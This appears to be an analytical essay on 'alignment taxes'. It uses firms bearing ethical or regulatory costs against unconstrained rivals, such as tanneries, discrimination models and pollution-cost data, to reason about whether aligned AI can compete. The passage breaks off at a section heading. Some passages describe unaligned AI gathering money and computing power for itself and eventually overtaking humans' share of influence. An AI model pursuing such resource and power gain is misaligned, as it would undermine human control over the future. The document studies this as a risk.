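# Firms that bear ethical or regulatory costs against unconstrained rivals, and what they suggest about alignment taxes

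## Alignment taxes and the argument from firms

An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned alternative. An aligned system reliably does what the people it serves intend, rather than pursuing something else. Paul Christiano, who formerly ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a slightly weaker definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He called a system aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do, even if it fails.

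The alignment tax matters because some competitors can avoid it. A developer that skips alignment work can sell a cheaper or faster product, and an unaligned system that gathers money and computing power for itself avoids the tax entirely. Firms have long faced a similar problem. For example, a tannery that treats its waste water may compete with one that pipes it into the river. The history of such firms is one of the few long records of how this kind of handicap affects those who bear it, though how much of that record applies to AI is an open question.

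### What the tax consists of

Christiano used the phrase in an August 2019 talk, the earliest use listed in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The word "tax" is slightly misleading, because no government collects it and, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, the term covers developers' time, extra computing and worse performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to total, where aligning a system destroys everything it was good for, and the interesting cases lie in between.

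Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the tax further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task, which he proposed to measure by the extra computing the aligned model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the spending on researchers, computing and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the product is fit to release. For the tannery, these correspond to a higher cost per hide, the cost of the treatment plant, and a late opening. A developer can spread a one-off development cost over many sales, but a performance tax applies to every use.

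Christiano, as summarized on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, sees two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get actors to bear it, by persuading them individually or by arranging for whole groups to bear it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. The tax only has to fall to a level that developers will tolerate. The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to pollution, where climate policy tries to stop people from emitting greenhouse gases and engineers try to make it as cheap as possible not to emit them.

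### The 99 percent argument

Whether an alignment tax is too large depends on what would happen without one, and Christiano provides a baseline for that case. Suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, a group of humans with aligned AI and similar resources can do as well. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, no group has reason to expect less influence than the AI gets, so humans should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

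"Stealing" is a term from game theory. The aligned AI finds good strategies by the same kind of search that the unaligned AI would use, so it doesn't have to spy. Humans don't have to be good at the work themselves either. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared the situation to hiring a security guard to protect one's children, who works in service of the parents' values. He thinks human labor will be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but that this alone does not determine whether human values will be uncompetitive too.

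Jessica Taylor had earlier proved the mathematical core of the argument in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share of some prize. No share is negative and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on the moves and not on which player makes them. Taylor showed that if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows the other side's policy, it can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on average, whatever the unknown facts about the environment. With *k* = 100 this is the 99% case. The proof takes a few lines:

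- The majority splits into *k* − 1 groups, each the size of the minority, and every group chooses its actions by the minority's own policy.
- By symmetry, all *k* groups, the minority included, expect the same share *s*.
- The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so *s* is at most 1/*k*, and the majority gets the rest.

Taylor was cautious about how far this applies. In the real world, the best action depends on one's circumstances, so "the same action" has to mean something like the same way of turning circumstances into a plan, and she did not think it was obvious how to copy that.

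An alignment tax breaks the symmetry directly, because the same move no longer brings the same return. How much harm this does depends on whether the loss recurs. A one-time tax that destroys 10% of what the humans hold lowers their share from 99% to about 98.9%, which hardly matters. But if every round of reinvestment leaves each human group with 10% less than an untaxed group would have, the ratio of human to AI holdings after *n* rounds is 99 × 0.9ⁿ, and the AI catches up after about 44 rounds. With a recurring tax of 1%, it catches up after about 457. Any recurring tax, however small, eventually puts the AI ahead if nothing interrupts it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor who loses half of his $100 to a rival firm. The firm then triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles his. After one year he has 40% of the total, and after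 ten years less than 2%.

Forty-four rounds could take less than a year or several decades, depending on how long each round lasts. The calculation also treats influence as growing only through reinvestment, with no theft, threats or sabotage. Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and he considers a failure to solve alignment the most important.

The majority may have a better option than matching its rival move for move. Taylor also proved that in some symmetric games a coalition of more than half the players can take nearly everything. Her example is a game that rewards only those who pick the most popular action, so a majority acting together decides which action is rewarded. The game is artificial, but an industry can resemble it if most firms accept a standard and can refuse to deal with those that don't. Such a refusal would be a stronger form of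 Christiano's "pay it together" response, since the group would also penalize outsiders for staying out.

### Two kinds of tax and two kinds of firm

Carlsmith separates the handicap of having to point an AI at good goals from the handicap that comes from the goals themselves. Pointing an AI at good goals may be harder because goodness is hard to measure. Clicks are easy to measure, so a developer who only wants clicks gets there sooner. The second handicap would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, because an AI that will not lie, cheat or steal gives up whatever those acts would have earned. Philosophers call such rules deontological constraints, which forbid an act even where it would do some good.

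Both costs have counterparts among firms. The cost of pointing resembles what a firm pays for compliance. A tannery with a treatment plant sells the same leather to the same customers as its rival, and a better filter shrinks the difference in their costs, perhaps to nothing. The cost of content resembles the profit a firm gives up by turning down business, as when a bank refuses to hold money for arms smugglers. The bank has no equivalent of a better filter, and its cost grows as smuggling becomes more lucrative. So reducing the tax, in Christiano's sense, lowers the cost of pointing but does very little about the cost of content. Someone has to be willing to pay that cost, or to stop other banks from taking the accounts.

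The analogy is imperfect in at least one respect, because a tannery can test its wastewater, while an AI developer often cannot tell how much its spending on alignment has achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted. A firm that does not know whether its safety measures work will find the expense harder to defend.

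Carlsmith makes another distinction that applies to firms, between competition that leaves everyone worse off and competition that favors one side. In an arms race, both countries would rather have smaller arsenals, so an agreement would serve them both, though it may be hard to reach. A rival that prefers things as they are has no reason to agree. His extreme case is a "locust-like" value system devoted only to growth and consumption. The tannery faces milder versions of both problems. Some of its rivals would gladly treat their waste if everyone else did, and others stay in business only because they leave theirs untreated.

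### The argument from firms

People already use the behavior of firms in other industries to predict what AI companies will do, mostly in passing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes a participant who expects competition to push AI companies into releasing models even when they know that outsized harms are probable. The participant says the car and chemical industries behaved this way, and suspects the pressure will be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. This is one person's comment, not a finding of the panel, but it contains an argument that runs roughly as follows.

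1. Some firms bear the cost of a standard that at least one rival does not bear.
2. Some of these firms persist.
3. They persist under conditions that one can identify.
4. Aligned AI will meet those conditions (the hopeful version), or it will not (the pessimistic version).

The conclusion is that aligned AI can, or cannot, hold its own against unaligned AI in spite of the tax.

Few people would dispute premise 1. In this report, such a firm is a constrained firm, and the extra cost it bears per unit is its cost disadvantage. The market often fails to repay that cost, since the people the standard protects may be neither the firm's customers nor its owners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about AI, noting that many of the potential harms fall on third parties and that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that prioritize speed.

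Premise 2 is weak because a single surviving firm makes it true, so a story about an admirable company proves very little. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, since without it the survivors might have been lucky. Plausible conditions for survival include a law that also binds rivals, customers who pay extra for the standard, or profits large enough to absorb the cost.

Optimists and pessimists can agree on all of this and still disagree about premise 4. Leike gives a reason for pessimism, judging that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) is more hopeful, objecting that capability can't be measured on a single scale and that constraints often make an AI system worth paying for. Leike partly agrees, reporting that most of OpenAI's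 customers preferred a model trained to follow instructions to a raw model of similar size. Where customers have that preference, the constraints don't put a firm at a competitive disadvantage.

Another hopeful reply accepts the tax but tries to confine it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving very expensive, very safe systems for the few actions that could be catastrophic. If one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much, the whole system costs only about 10% more. That arithmetic is right, but Leike thought a 10% tax might lose a company many of its customers. The two sides could agree on the size of the tax and still disagree entirely about the market in which companies would pay it, which is why the conditions in premise 3 need careful attention.

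Those conditions can also change. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company invests in responsible development until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere, and how a race raises the return on speed. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once the technology arrives. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can improve outcomes in some of the cases they study. So premise 4 may be false of one market for AI and true of another, and governments have some influence over which kind of market they get.

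The argument is also much stronger when the rival is a careless AI developer than when it is an unaligned AI system acting for itself, as in the 99% case. The comparison with firms is close to literal for developers, since they are firms, but for an AI system it is an analogy and needs a separate defense.

### What counts as persisting

"Persist" in premises 2 and 3 can mean that the firm is still trading, that it keeps its market share, or that somebody still applies the standard.

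The tannery can lose its standard, its market share or the business itself without losing all three. If it quietly switches off the treatment plant, it can stay in business and hold its share, but the standard is lost. If it keeps the plant running and sells only to a few customers who pay extra for clean leather, the firm and the standard survive, but it loses market share. If it goes bankrupt a year before a new law makes every tannery treat its waste, the standard outlives the firm.

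For AI, the survival of the firm is the least interesting of these, because a developer that stays solvent by giving up on alignment has made the problem worse. The survey participant seems to have had this in mind, since the comment describes firms that know about the harm and go ahead, not careful firms that go under. Alignment researchers care about whether the standard survives in the systems that matter. The strategy-stealing argument is about share, and by that measure the tannery with its few loyal customers has failed, even though a study of bankruptcies would count it as a success.

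The trend in a firm's market share matters more than the size of the loss. A constrained firm that drops from 30% of its market to 25% and stays there has in effect borne a one-time tax. If it keeps losing share after that, the tax is recurring, the kind that eventually leaves almost nothing in the 99% example. A researcher who compares the firm's share at only two dates cannot tell which kind of tax it faces.

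## When competition drives out costly ethics, in theory

Cheaper rivals can bankrupt a tannery that treats its waste, or convince its owner that clean water is no longer worth the money. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer described a mechanism that can lead to either outcome.

### How a rival's savings weaken an owner's ethics

Shleifer assumes that owners care about behaving ethically, but that ethical conduct is a normal good, the economists' term for something people buy more of as they get richer. One of his examples is child labor. Children are cheaper to employ than adults, even allowing for how much less they produce, and the mechanism runs as follows:

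1. One firm hires children, and its costs fall.
2. It cuts its price, and its competitors have to lower theirs to keep their customers.
3. The competitors' owners now earn less, although they have changed nothing about how they run their firms.
4. With less income, they will give up less money for the sake of ethics, and some of them hire children too.
5. Prices fall further, which puts pressure on the owners who are still holding out.

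If competition has already eliminated profits, the owners who still hire only adults at step 4 go out of business.

Shleifer's main point is that this can happen without anyone being especially greedy. He makes similar arguments about corruption, executive pay, earnings manipulation and universities' commercial ventures. Competition spreads misconduct only when it is profitable, though. An importer who bribes his way out of a tariff lowers his costs, so his competitors have to do the same. But if he has to pay a bribe for a permit he was entitled to anyway, his costs rise and he has good reason to complain.

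Owners can keep up costly ethical practices for longer if they earn rents, meaning profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. Shleifer thinks protesters can persuade Nike not to hire children because its brand name earns it rents, and that moral appeals work best on universities with large endowments. A subcontractor without a brand has no such rents to give up. He doubts that consumers will help such firms, since most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. He also expects governments to fail in most attempts to stop practices that cut costs, especially where enforcement is weak, but the essay has no data on how often they fail.

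Shleifer is still optimistic about the long run. Competition drives economic growth, and he expects richer societies to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through their governments. He also thinks their moral views become less tribal. If he is right, competition could erode ethics in one generation and improve it over several, though some ethical firms could go bankrupt before it improves.

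### The same mechanism in Becker's theory of discrimination

Shleifer's analysis is closely related to Gary Becker's 1957 study of racial discrimination, in which the preference that costs firms money is a bad one. In Becker's model, as described in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann 2011), a prejudiced employer acts as if each black worker cost the wage plus an extra amount *d*, which is the employer's dislike expressed in money. He hires black workers only if they earn less than equally productive white workers by more than *d*. If the gap is smaller, he hires only white workers and pays more for the same work. Employers with a smaller *d* therefore make more profit and expand, which raises demand for black workers and narrows the wage gap, or closes it if there are enough unprejudiced employers.

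A prejudiced employer and a tanner who avoids polluting both give up profit for the sake of something else. If competition drives prejudiced employers out of business, it should drive out clean tanneries too.

Becker himself was more careful. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), he wrote that the fate of discriminating employers depends on how tastes for discrimination vary among potential employers and on how firms' output depends on their inputs. If unprejudiced firms become less efficient as they grow, for example, they may never take over the whole market. He also considered customers and fellow workers far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and saw no general reason for competition to remove their prejudices. Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015) explains that customers who refuse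 to deal with black employees subsidize the discrimination by paying higher prices. Customers who pay extra for clean leather could keep a clean tannery open in the same way.

Even an owner's taste may survive competition. Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, changed Becker's model so that employers favor white workers instead of disliking black ones, and found that both these employers and neutral ones can survive in the long run. The change matters because it affects who wants to leave the industry. An owner who hates polluting can avoid it by selling her tannery, but one who enjoys running a clean tannery would lose that satisfaction if she sold, so she may keep it going on a profit that would make others sell.

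The evidence doesn't show that competition eliminates discrimination. Lang and Lehmann put the wage gap between black and white American men at around 10% after allowing for other differences, and it has not fallen in step with the prejudice people admit to in surveys, which has steadily declined. Something other than employers' prejudice may be sustaining the gap. One result they report, from Kerwin Charles and Jonathan Guryan, does fit Becker's model well, because the least prejudiced people seem to determine the size of the gap. Across states, the gap rises with the prejudice of the least prejudiced tenth of the population and has no relation to the prejudice of the typical or the most prejudiced person.

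### A two-firm example

How much a cost disadvantage hurts depends on the markup, the gap between a firm's price and its cost per unit. Suppose two tanneries share a market of 100 hides a week, and each one's share of the market is

½ − *s* × (own price − rival's price),

where *s* measures how readily customers switch. Each owner sets the price that earns the most profit. Raising the price by $1 brings in an extra $1 on every hide the firm still sells, but loses the markup on the customers who leave. These balance when the markup equals the firm's share divided by *s*. Two equal firms have half the market each, so both charge a markup of *m* = 1/(2*s*).

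Now give one firm an extra cost of *D* per hide. It raises its price by two thirds of *D* and absorbs the rest. Its rival, facing a weaker competitor, raises its own price by one third of *D*. The difference in price is therefore *D*/3, and the constrained firm's share is

½ − *D*/(6*m*).

Its markup shrinks to *m* − *D*/3. Share and markup both reach zero at *D* = 3*m*, when the rival has the whole market. With an extra cost of $5 a hide, the outcome ranges from an inconvenience to ruin:

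| Markup when the firms are equal | Constrained firm's market share | Its profit, compared with an equal firm's |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 46% | 84% |
| $10 | 42% | 69% |
| $5 | 33% | 44% |
| $2 | 8% | 3% |
| $1 | none | none |

The example also shows what Shleifer means by a fall in income. Suppose both tanneries treat their waste at a cost of $5 a hide, and each earns $500 a week at a markup of $10. If one stops, the other owner's profit falls to $347, even though she has changed nothing. Treating her waste now costs her less in forgone profit, because she would gain only $153 a week by stopping, compared with $181 when both firms treated theirs. So if she stops too, it is because her income has fallen, not because treatment has become more costly to her.

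Fixed costs reduce the cost disadvantage a constrained firm can survive. If each firm must also pay *F* dollars a week however many hides it sells, the constrained firm survives only if *D* is no more than 3*m* × (1 − √(*F*/50*m*)). At a markup of $10, fixed costs of $125 a week cut the limit from $30 a hide to $15. Fixed costs of $405 cut it to $3, and the firm that kept 42% of the market has to close. If fixed costs use up the whole $500, any cost disadvantage forces the constrained firm to close. So a high markup protects a constrained firm only if it leaves some rent after fixed costs.

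In this model the loss of share happens only once, like the one-time tax in the 99% argument, partly because neither firm reinvests its profits. The cheaper firm earns $681 a week and the other earns $347, so if both spent their profits on better machinery, the gap between them might keep growing.

### Why thinner markups can make ethics cheaper

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole prove in *The Morality of Markets* (2023) that, under certain conditions, the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. This seems to contradict Shleifer's conclusion.

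When customers switch easily, a firm loses more of them if it makes an ethical choice that puts them off. But easy switching also lowers markups, so the firm loses less profit on each one. The two effects cancel exactly. In the tannery example, a firm that raises its price by $1 loses a fraction *s* of the market and a profit of *m* on each of those customers, and *s* × *m* is ½ however easily customers switch.

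In their model, an owner maximizes profit plus α times the good or harm that the industry does, where α is how much she cares. If *a* is how ethically she behaves, her best choice satisfies

α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

The left side is the value she places, per unit sold, on the extra good that slightly better conduct does. The right side is the extra cost per unit plus the discount customers would want for accepting the more ethical version, which is negative if they prefer it. Her sales multiply every term, so they cancel, along with everything else about demand. If stricter treatment adds $1 to the cost of a hide and she values the cleaner water at $1.20 per hide, she adopts it whether she sells ten hides or ten thousand.

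The proof needs three conditions, and each can fail.

- **Owners care about consequences, in proportion to how much they sell.** An owner who follows a rule for its own sake cares about the act itself, like the AI in Carlsmith's example that will not lie, cheat or steal. The profit she gives up grows with her sales, but the value she places on keeping the rule doesn't. Competition that makes the surviving firms larger then weakens her resolve, while competition that splits the market among more firms strengthens it.
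- **Prices are flexible.** A doctor whose fees the state has fixed can't attract patients by charging less, but he can attract them by signing sick notes for healthy people. More competition then makes conduct worse. If patients prefer honest doctors, it makes conduct better.
- **Returns are constant, in the sense that the cost of behaving better is proportional to output.** Chemicals for treating waste fit this condition, but the treatment plant does not. A tannery that has lost half its customers pays twice as much per hide for the same plant. Leike's development tax is a cost of this kind.

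The formula also makes an assumption that they don't list with the other three, which is that the weight α stays the same whatever the owner earns. Shleifer instead assumes that owners care less about ethics, relative to money, as they get poorer. So they and Shleifer disagree largely about whether a fall in income weakens an owner's concern for ethics. The finance scholar John Thanassoulis, in *Competition and Misconduct* (2023), calls it debatable that richer people are more ethical.

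### Firms that have to break even

A firm may be willing to bear an ethical cost but unable to afford it. Suppose the clean tanner values treated water at $6 a hide, $1 more than the treatment costs. Each hide she sells in place of her polluting rival is worth $6 to her on top of the money, so she prices as if her costs were $1 below the rival's. When the usual markup is $10, she takes 52% of the market and still earns $4.33 a hide. When it is $1, she would like to take two thirds of the market, at a loss of $4.67 a hide. She is equally ethical in both markets, as Dewatripont and Tirole's result predicts, but in the more competitive one she needs someone to cover her losses.

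Most firms have no such backer. Dewatripont and Tirole's Proposition 5 also requires every firm to at least break even, and applies to a market with both nonprofits and for-profits, where the for-profits have different values of α. The nonprofits and the most ethical for-profits have no markup left to cut. They all behave alike, and more ethically than the firms that still earn a markup.

Now suppose buyers prefer the unethical product, as when a patient wants opioids he shouldn't have or an advertiser hides a product's flaws. As competition intensifies, every firm's conduct converges on that of the least ethical for-profit. An ethical firm would normally charge less to make up for its less attractive product, but its price is already at cost. Customers will leave over the smallest difference, so the firm can keep them only by matching what the least ethical firm offers. Even if every firm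 in the market is a nonprofit behaving as well as possible, their conduct falls to nearly that level when one such for-profit enters. Dewatripont and Tirole think this pattern fits evidence on American hospitals.

This resembles Charles and Guryan's finding that wages depend on the employers with the weakest taste for discrimination. It also means that the average firm's ethics are a poor guide to how firms behave in a fiercely competitive market. But firms don't have to converge on the worst possible conduct. Workers who accept lower pay at a cleaner firm, and investors who accept lower returns, reduce its costs even under intense competition. Markets also only approach this convergence as competition intensifies, and at moderate levels of competition the more ethical firms still behave better.

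### Laboratory markets

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) tested whether ethical conduct survives competition in small laboratory markets. A 2013 working paper by Bartling and Weber, with the same title, describes the Swiss part of the experiment in detail. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, and ran for 24 rounds. A product was worth 50 points to its buyer. The harmful version cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, while the harmless version cost the seller 10 points. If everyone had cared only about their own earnings, they would have traded only the harmful version.

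Harmless products made up 44% of purchases, and their share held steady. Buyers paid extra for them, about 5 points by the end, so buyers and sellers split the cost roughly evenly. With eight sellers instead of six, prices fell but the harmless share was 54%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Dewatripont and Tirole cite this as consistent with their result.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether ethical sellers survive. Each seller could sell only one unit a round, so a cheap seller could never take more than a fifth of the market, and everyone started each round with 100 points, so nobody could go bankrupt. The experiment shows that many people will pay for ethical conduct under competition, but its rules prevent a cheaper rival from winning in the usual way.

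The harmful version was more common in markets in China than in Switzerland, although outside the market people in the two countries showed similar concern for others. In both countries, buyers showed less concern than people making comparable choices on their own. *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (2019) repeated the basic finding and found that spreading the harm over many people made little difference. Bartling and Weber contrast their work with an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which trading led to the death of a mouse and people became less concerned as they traded. Those traders had no harmless version to choose, so they could behave ethically only by not trading.

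*Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, by Bartling, Valero and Weber, reports a similar experiment that tested the assumption behind Shleifer's optimism. The experiment raised buyers' incomes partway through, in markets where one seller could serve everybody. Buyers then chose less harmful products, but the effect was clear only for very large increases, comparable to the growth in China's income per person between 2006 and 2017. Sellers also kept part of what buyers were willing to pay as a higher markup. In a smaller experiment by Jana Friedrichsen, which the paper cites, richer buyers chose the responsible product 10% of the time, against 18% for poorer buyers. Neither experiment varied the incomes of owners, where Shleifer's mechanism starts. Growth may help, but the evidence suggests that it would help slowly.

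### Which misconduct competition sustains

Fear of punishment also keeps firms honest, and competition can weaken it. In Thanassoulis's model, firms set prices, customers choose among them, and each owner then secretly decides how much to cheat. The profit from cheating, the owner's guilt and the penalty all grow in proportion to the number of customers, so a firm that loses half its customers behaves as before. But the penalty also depends on the markup, because a convicted firm forfeits part of its profit. A firm whose markup falls therefore has less to lose and cheats more.

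The effect of new competitors therefore depends on whether they raise or lower markups. In a mass market, where products are similar, they lower markups and cheating rises. In a niche market, existing firms respond by charging their most loyal customers more, so markups rise and cheating falls. The number of firms alone is not enough to predict misconduct. Payment protection insurance was missold in a British market with more than 6,600 active firms, while the LIBOR scandal involved a benchmark interest rate set by no more than 18 banks.

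Some acts repel people whatever their scale. Thanassoulis guesses that bankers feel this way about money laundering but not about misselling, and he treats the revulsion as a fixed cost of doing wrong. In his model, a small firm in a crowded market can't earn enough from laundering to outweigh the revulsion, so crowded markets stay clean. A market with a few larger firms can settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct. This is nearly the reverse of Shleifer's prediction, because the least profitable firms behave best.

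A constrained firm can make its rival more honest. In the tannery example, the rival's markup rose from $10 to $11.67 when its competitor took on the extra $5 cost. In Thanassoulis's mass market, a higher markup gives the rival more to lose if a regulator catches it cheating, so it behaves more honestly. He cites a study by Chuck Kwok and Solomon Tadesse that found less corruption among local firms after multinationals entered their market. The effect depends on regulators sometimes catching cheaters, so it can't replace enforcement.

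### What to look for

In these models, a costly standard is more likely to persist when:

- The extra cost is small compared with the markup. An extra cost of 4% of the price is ruinous where markups are 1% and bearable where they are 30%.
- The firm has rents left after paying its fixed costs, and something such as a brand or a limit on rivals' capacity stops competitors from taking them.
- Buyers will pay for the standard, or at least don't prefer the product made without it.
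- Owners, donors, workers or investors will accept less money when the firm can't otherwise break even, and go on doing so as their incomes fall.
- The cost of the standard shrinks when sales do, so that losing customers doesn't make it more expensive per unit.
- The least scrupulous competitor behaves tolerably well, or someone can keep it out of the market.
- Violators run a real risk of getting caught, and earn enough that a penalty would hurt.

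## How large the cost disadvantage is, and how much of it firms survive

To compare an ethical cost with a firm's markup, we first have to measure the cost, which can take several forms. A tannery that treats its waste spends money directly on chemicals and equipment, and it pays for the staff time needed to apply for permits and deal with inspectors. It also loses productivity, because some of its workers and machines treat water instead of producing hides. And it may forgo business by refusing orders it can't fill cleanly. These forms overlap, so adding them together would count some costs twice. For example, the employee who deals with inspectors draws a salary and also lowers the tannery's output per worker.

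### Spending and staff time

The fullest record of direct spending comes from a survey that the US Census Bureau sent to about 20,000 factories for 2005. From that survey, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures* reports that manufacturers spent $20.7 billion running pollution controls and $5.9 billion on new equipment. The running costs were about 0.4% of output. In the ten industries with the highest costs, they averaged roughly 3% of sales, compared with 9% for energy and 16% for labor, according to the World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*. Leather manufacturers, including tanneries, spent about 0.85% of sales on running their controls, two thirds of it to keep water clean.

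These figures probably miss some of the cost. The U.S. Census Bureau left out clothing makers and any plant with fewer than 20 employees. In *PACE Survey*, a review of earlier rounds, Ross, Gallaher and colleagues (2004) pointed out that the forms went to individual plants and so missed spending at headquarters, such as research. They also found that plants struggle to separate the cost of preventing pollution from the cost of ordinary improvements. A chimney filter is clearly a pollution expense, but when a new boiler is both cleaner and cheaper to run, it is hard to say how much of its cost went to reducing pollution. The figures are also old, since the Bureau last conducted the survey for 2005.

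A more basic difficulty is that spending puts a firm at a disadvantage only if its rivals spend less. If every American tannery spends 0.85% of its sales on pollution control, none of them is at a disadvantage to another. The disadvantage is the full 0.85% only when a rival spends nothing.

Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of a firm's wage bill went to complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. They used records of the jobs people held at individual workplaces and the tasks each job involves. The average was 1.34%, and a summary of the study gives a range of 1.3% to 3.3% for the average firm. For a manufacturer that spends 16% of its sales on labor, that range is 0.2% to 0.5% of sales. The estimate covers government rules in general, many of which have little to do with ethics.

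Mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. In the journal version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang report that this share is about 47% greater for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms, and 18% greater than for the largest. If compliance were a fixed cost, the smallest firms would spend the most per dollar of wages. Perhaps they avoid some of the cost through exemptions or infrequent inspections, while the largest firms can spread the cost of a legal department over more workers. A mid-sized firm would then have a cost disadvantage against both smaller and larger competitors.

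### Lost output, and the plants that closed

Total factor productivity is the output a plant gets from a given quantity of all its measured inputs combined. A scrubber on a chimney counts as capital and the person who maintains it counts as labor, but neither makes anything the plant can sell. So productivity falls when a plant has to add them, whether or not its accountants label them as environmental costs.

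The U.S. Clean Air Act gave economists a way to measure that fall. Each year the federal government lists the counties whose air fails a national standard for some pollutant. Heavy emitters of that pollutant in a listed county face stricter rules than similar plants in cleaner counties, and if they expand they must achieve the lowest possible emissions regardless of cost. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of plants from 1972 to 1993. They compared each plant's productivity in years when its county was listed and years when it was not, and used plants in cleaner industries to account for local booms and slumps. Listing cut heavy emitters' productivity by 2.6%. Because a competitor in a cleaner county escapes most of this loss, the estimate is closer to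 a true cost disadvantage than the spending survey.

The authors think their estimate understates the real loss, partly because they had to measure output in dollars. If a plant makes less but charges more, its revenue falls by less than its output. They could check this for ready-mixed concrete, because the Census Bureau also records its output in cubic yards. In listed counties, concrete plants' productivity fell by 0.6% when measured in dollars, while their prices rose by 2.7%. Measured in cubic yards, productivity fell by 3.3%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

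The other correction is for plants that closed. Listing raised the annual closure rate of heavy emitters by 0.4 percentage points, about a tenth of the usual 3.7%. The worst-hit plants were the most likely to close and drop out of the data, so measuring a standard's cost only from the surviving firms introduces survivorship bias. The spending survey has the same problem, since only plants still open in 2005 could fill it in.

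Researchers can't observe the productivity of closed plants, but they can estimate how much leaving those plants out changes the results. Suppose 6 plants out of 100 close, and all six had worse changes in productivity than the median. The median plant of the original 100 then ranks about 44th from the bottom among the 94 survivors, while the survivors' own median plant ranks about 47th. The difference between those two plants' productivity changes shows roughly how much the survivors' data understate the loss for the whole group. Greenstone and colleagues made this kind of correction separately for plants at ten levels of productivity, which raised the estimated loss from 2.6% to about 3.3%. Correcting for prices as well raised it to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars.

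Industries differed widely from the average. Before any correction, makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% of their productivity and makers of nonferrous metals about 6%, while pulp and paper plants gained 2.5%. Organic chemicals lost about $9.2 billion of output a year, compared with an uncorrected total of about $11 billion for all industries. Oil refineries in counties listed for carbon monoxide also appeared to become more productive. This result slightly supports the business scholar Michael Porter's argument that strict rules push firms to run their operations better, but the overall figures contradict it.

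The 4.8% productivity loss and the spending of less than 1% describe different groups of plants. The survey average for spending includes thousands of plants with hardly any pollution to control, while the productivity estimate covers heavy polluters in the most strictly regulated places. It is fairer to compare the 4.8% loss with the 3% that the ten most burdened industries spent, although that figure comes from a later period. Plants' accounts may well understate the cost of clean production, but probably not by a factor of five or ten.

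Forgone business has no comparable measure, because firms don't record the profit they would have made on orders they refused. This is a large omission, because forgone business is the counterpart of Carlsmith's cost of content, and for some firms it could be many times larger than their compliance spending. Figures of a few percent measure the cost of making the same product more carefully, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of staying out of a lucrative line of business.

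### How far apart competitors already are

A handicap of 3% to 5% seems small beside the ordinary productivity differences between competitors. *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson, 2003) compared American plants within each of 443 narrowly defined industries in 1977. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey, cites work that found ratios above five in China and India.

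If productivity within an industry roughly follows a bell curve, a 4.8% loss would move an average plant from the 50th percentile of its industry to about the 42nd. Even the 17% loss in organic chemicals would move an average plant there to about the 25th. Many plants at those levels are in business at any given time, which suggests that a typical constrained firm could operate at them too.

Inefficient plants can stay open because their customers can't easily switch to another supplier. Ice is much the same everywhere but expensive to ship, so an inefficient ice plant is safe from a better one several hundred miles away. Other plants make specialty goods that a mass producer doesn't offer. Household bleach sells for more under a famous name than the chemically identical generic, and some buyers stay with a supplier because it delivers quickly or because they have dealt with its manager for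 years. This fits Syverson's finding that industries with low transport costs and similar products, where switching is easier, have less variation in productivity and a more productive typical plant. However, his measures of how easily customers can switch explain only about an eighth of the differences among industries in how widely productivity varies.

### Profit decides who closes

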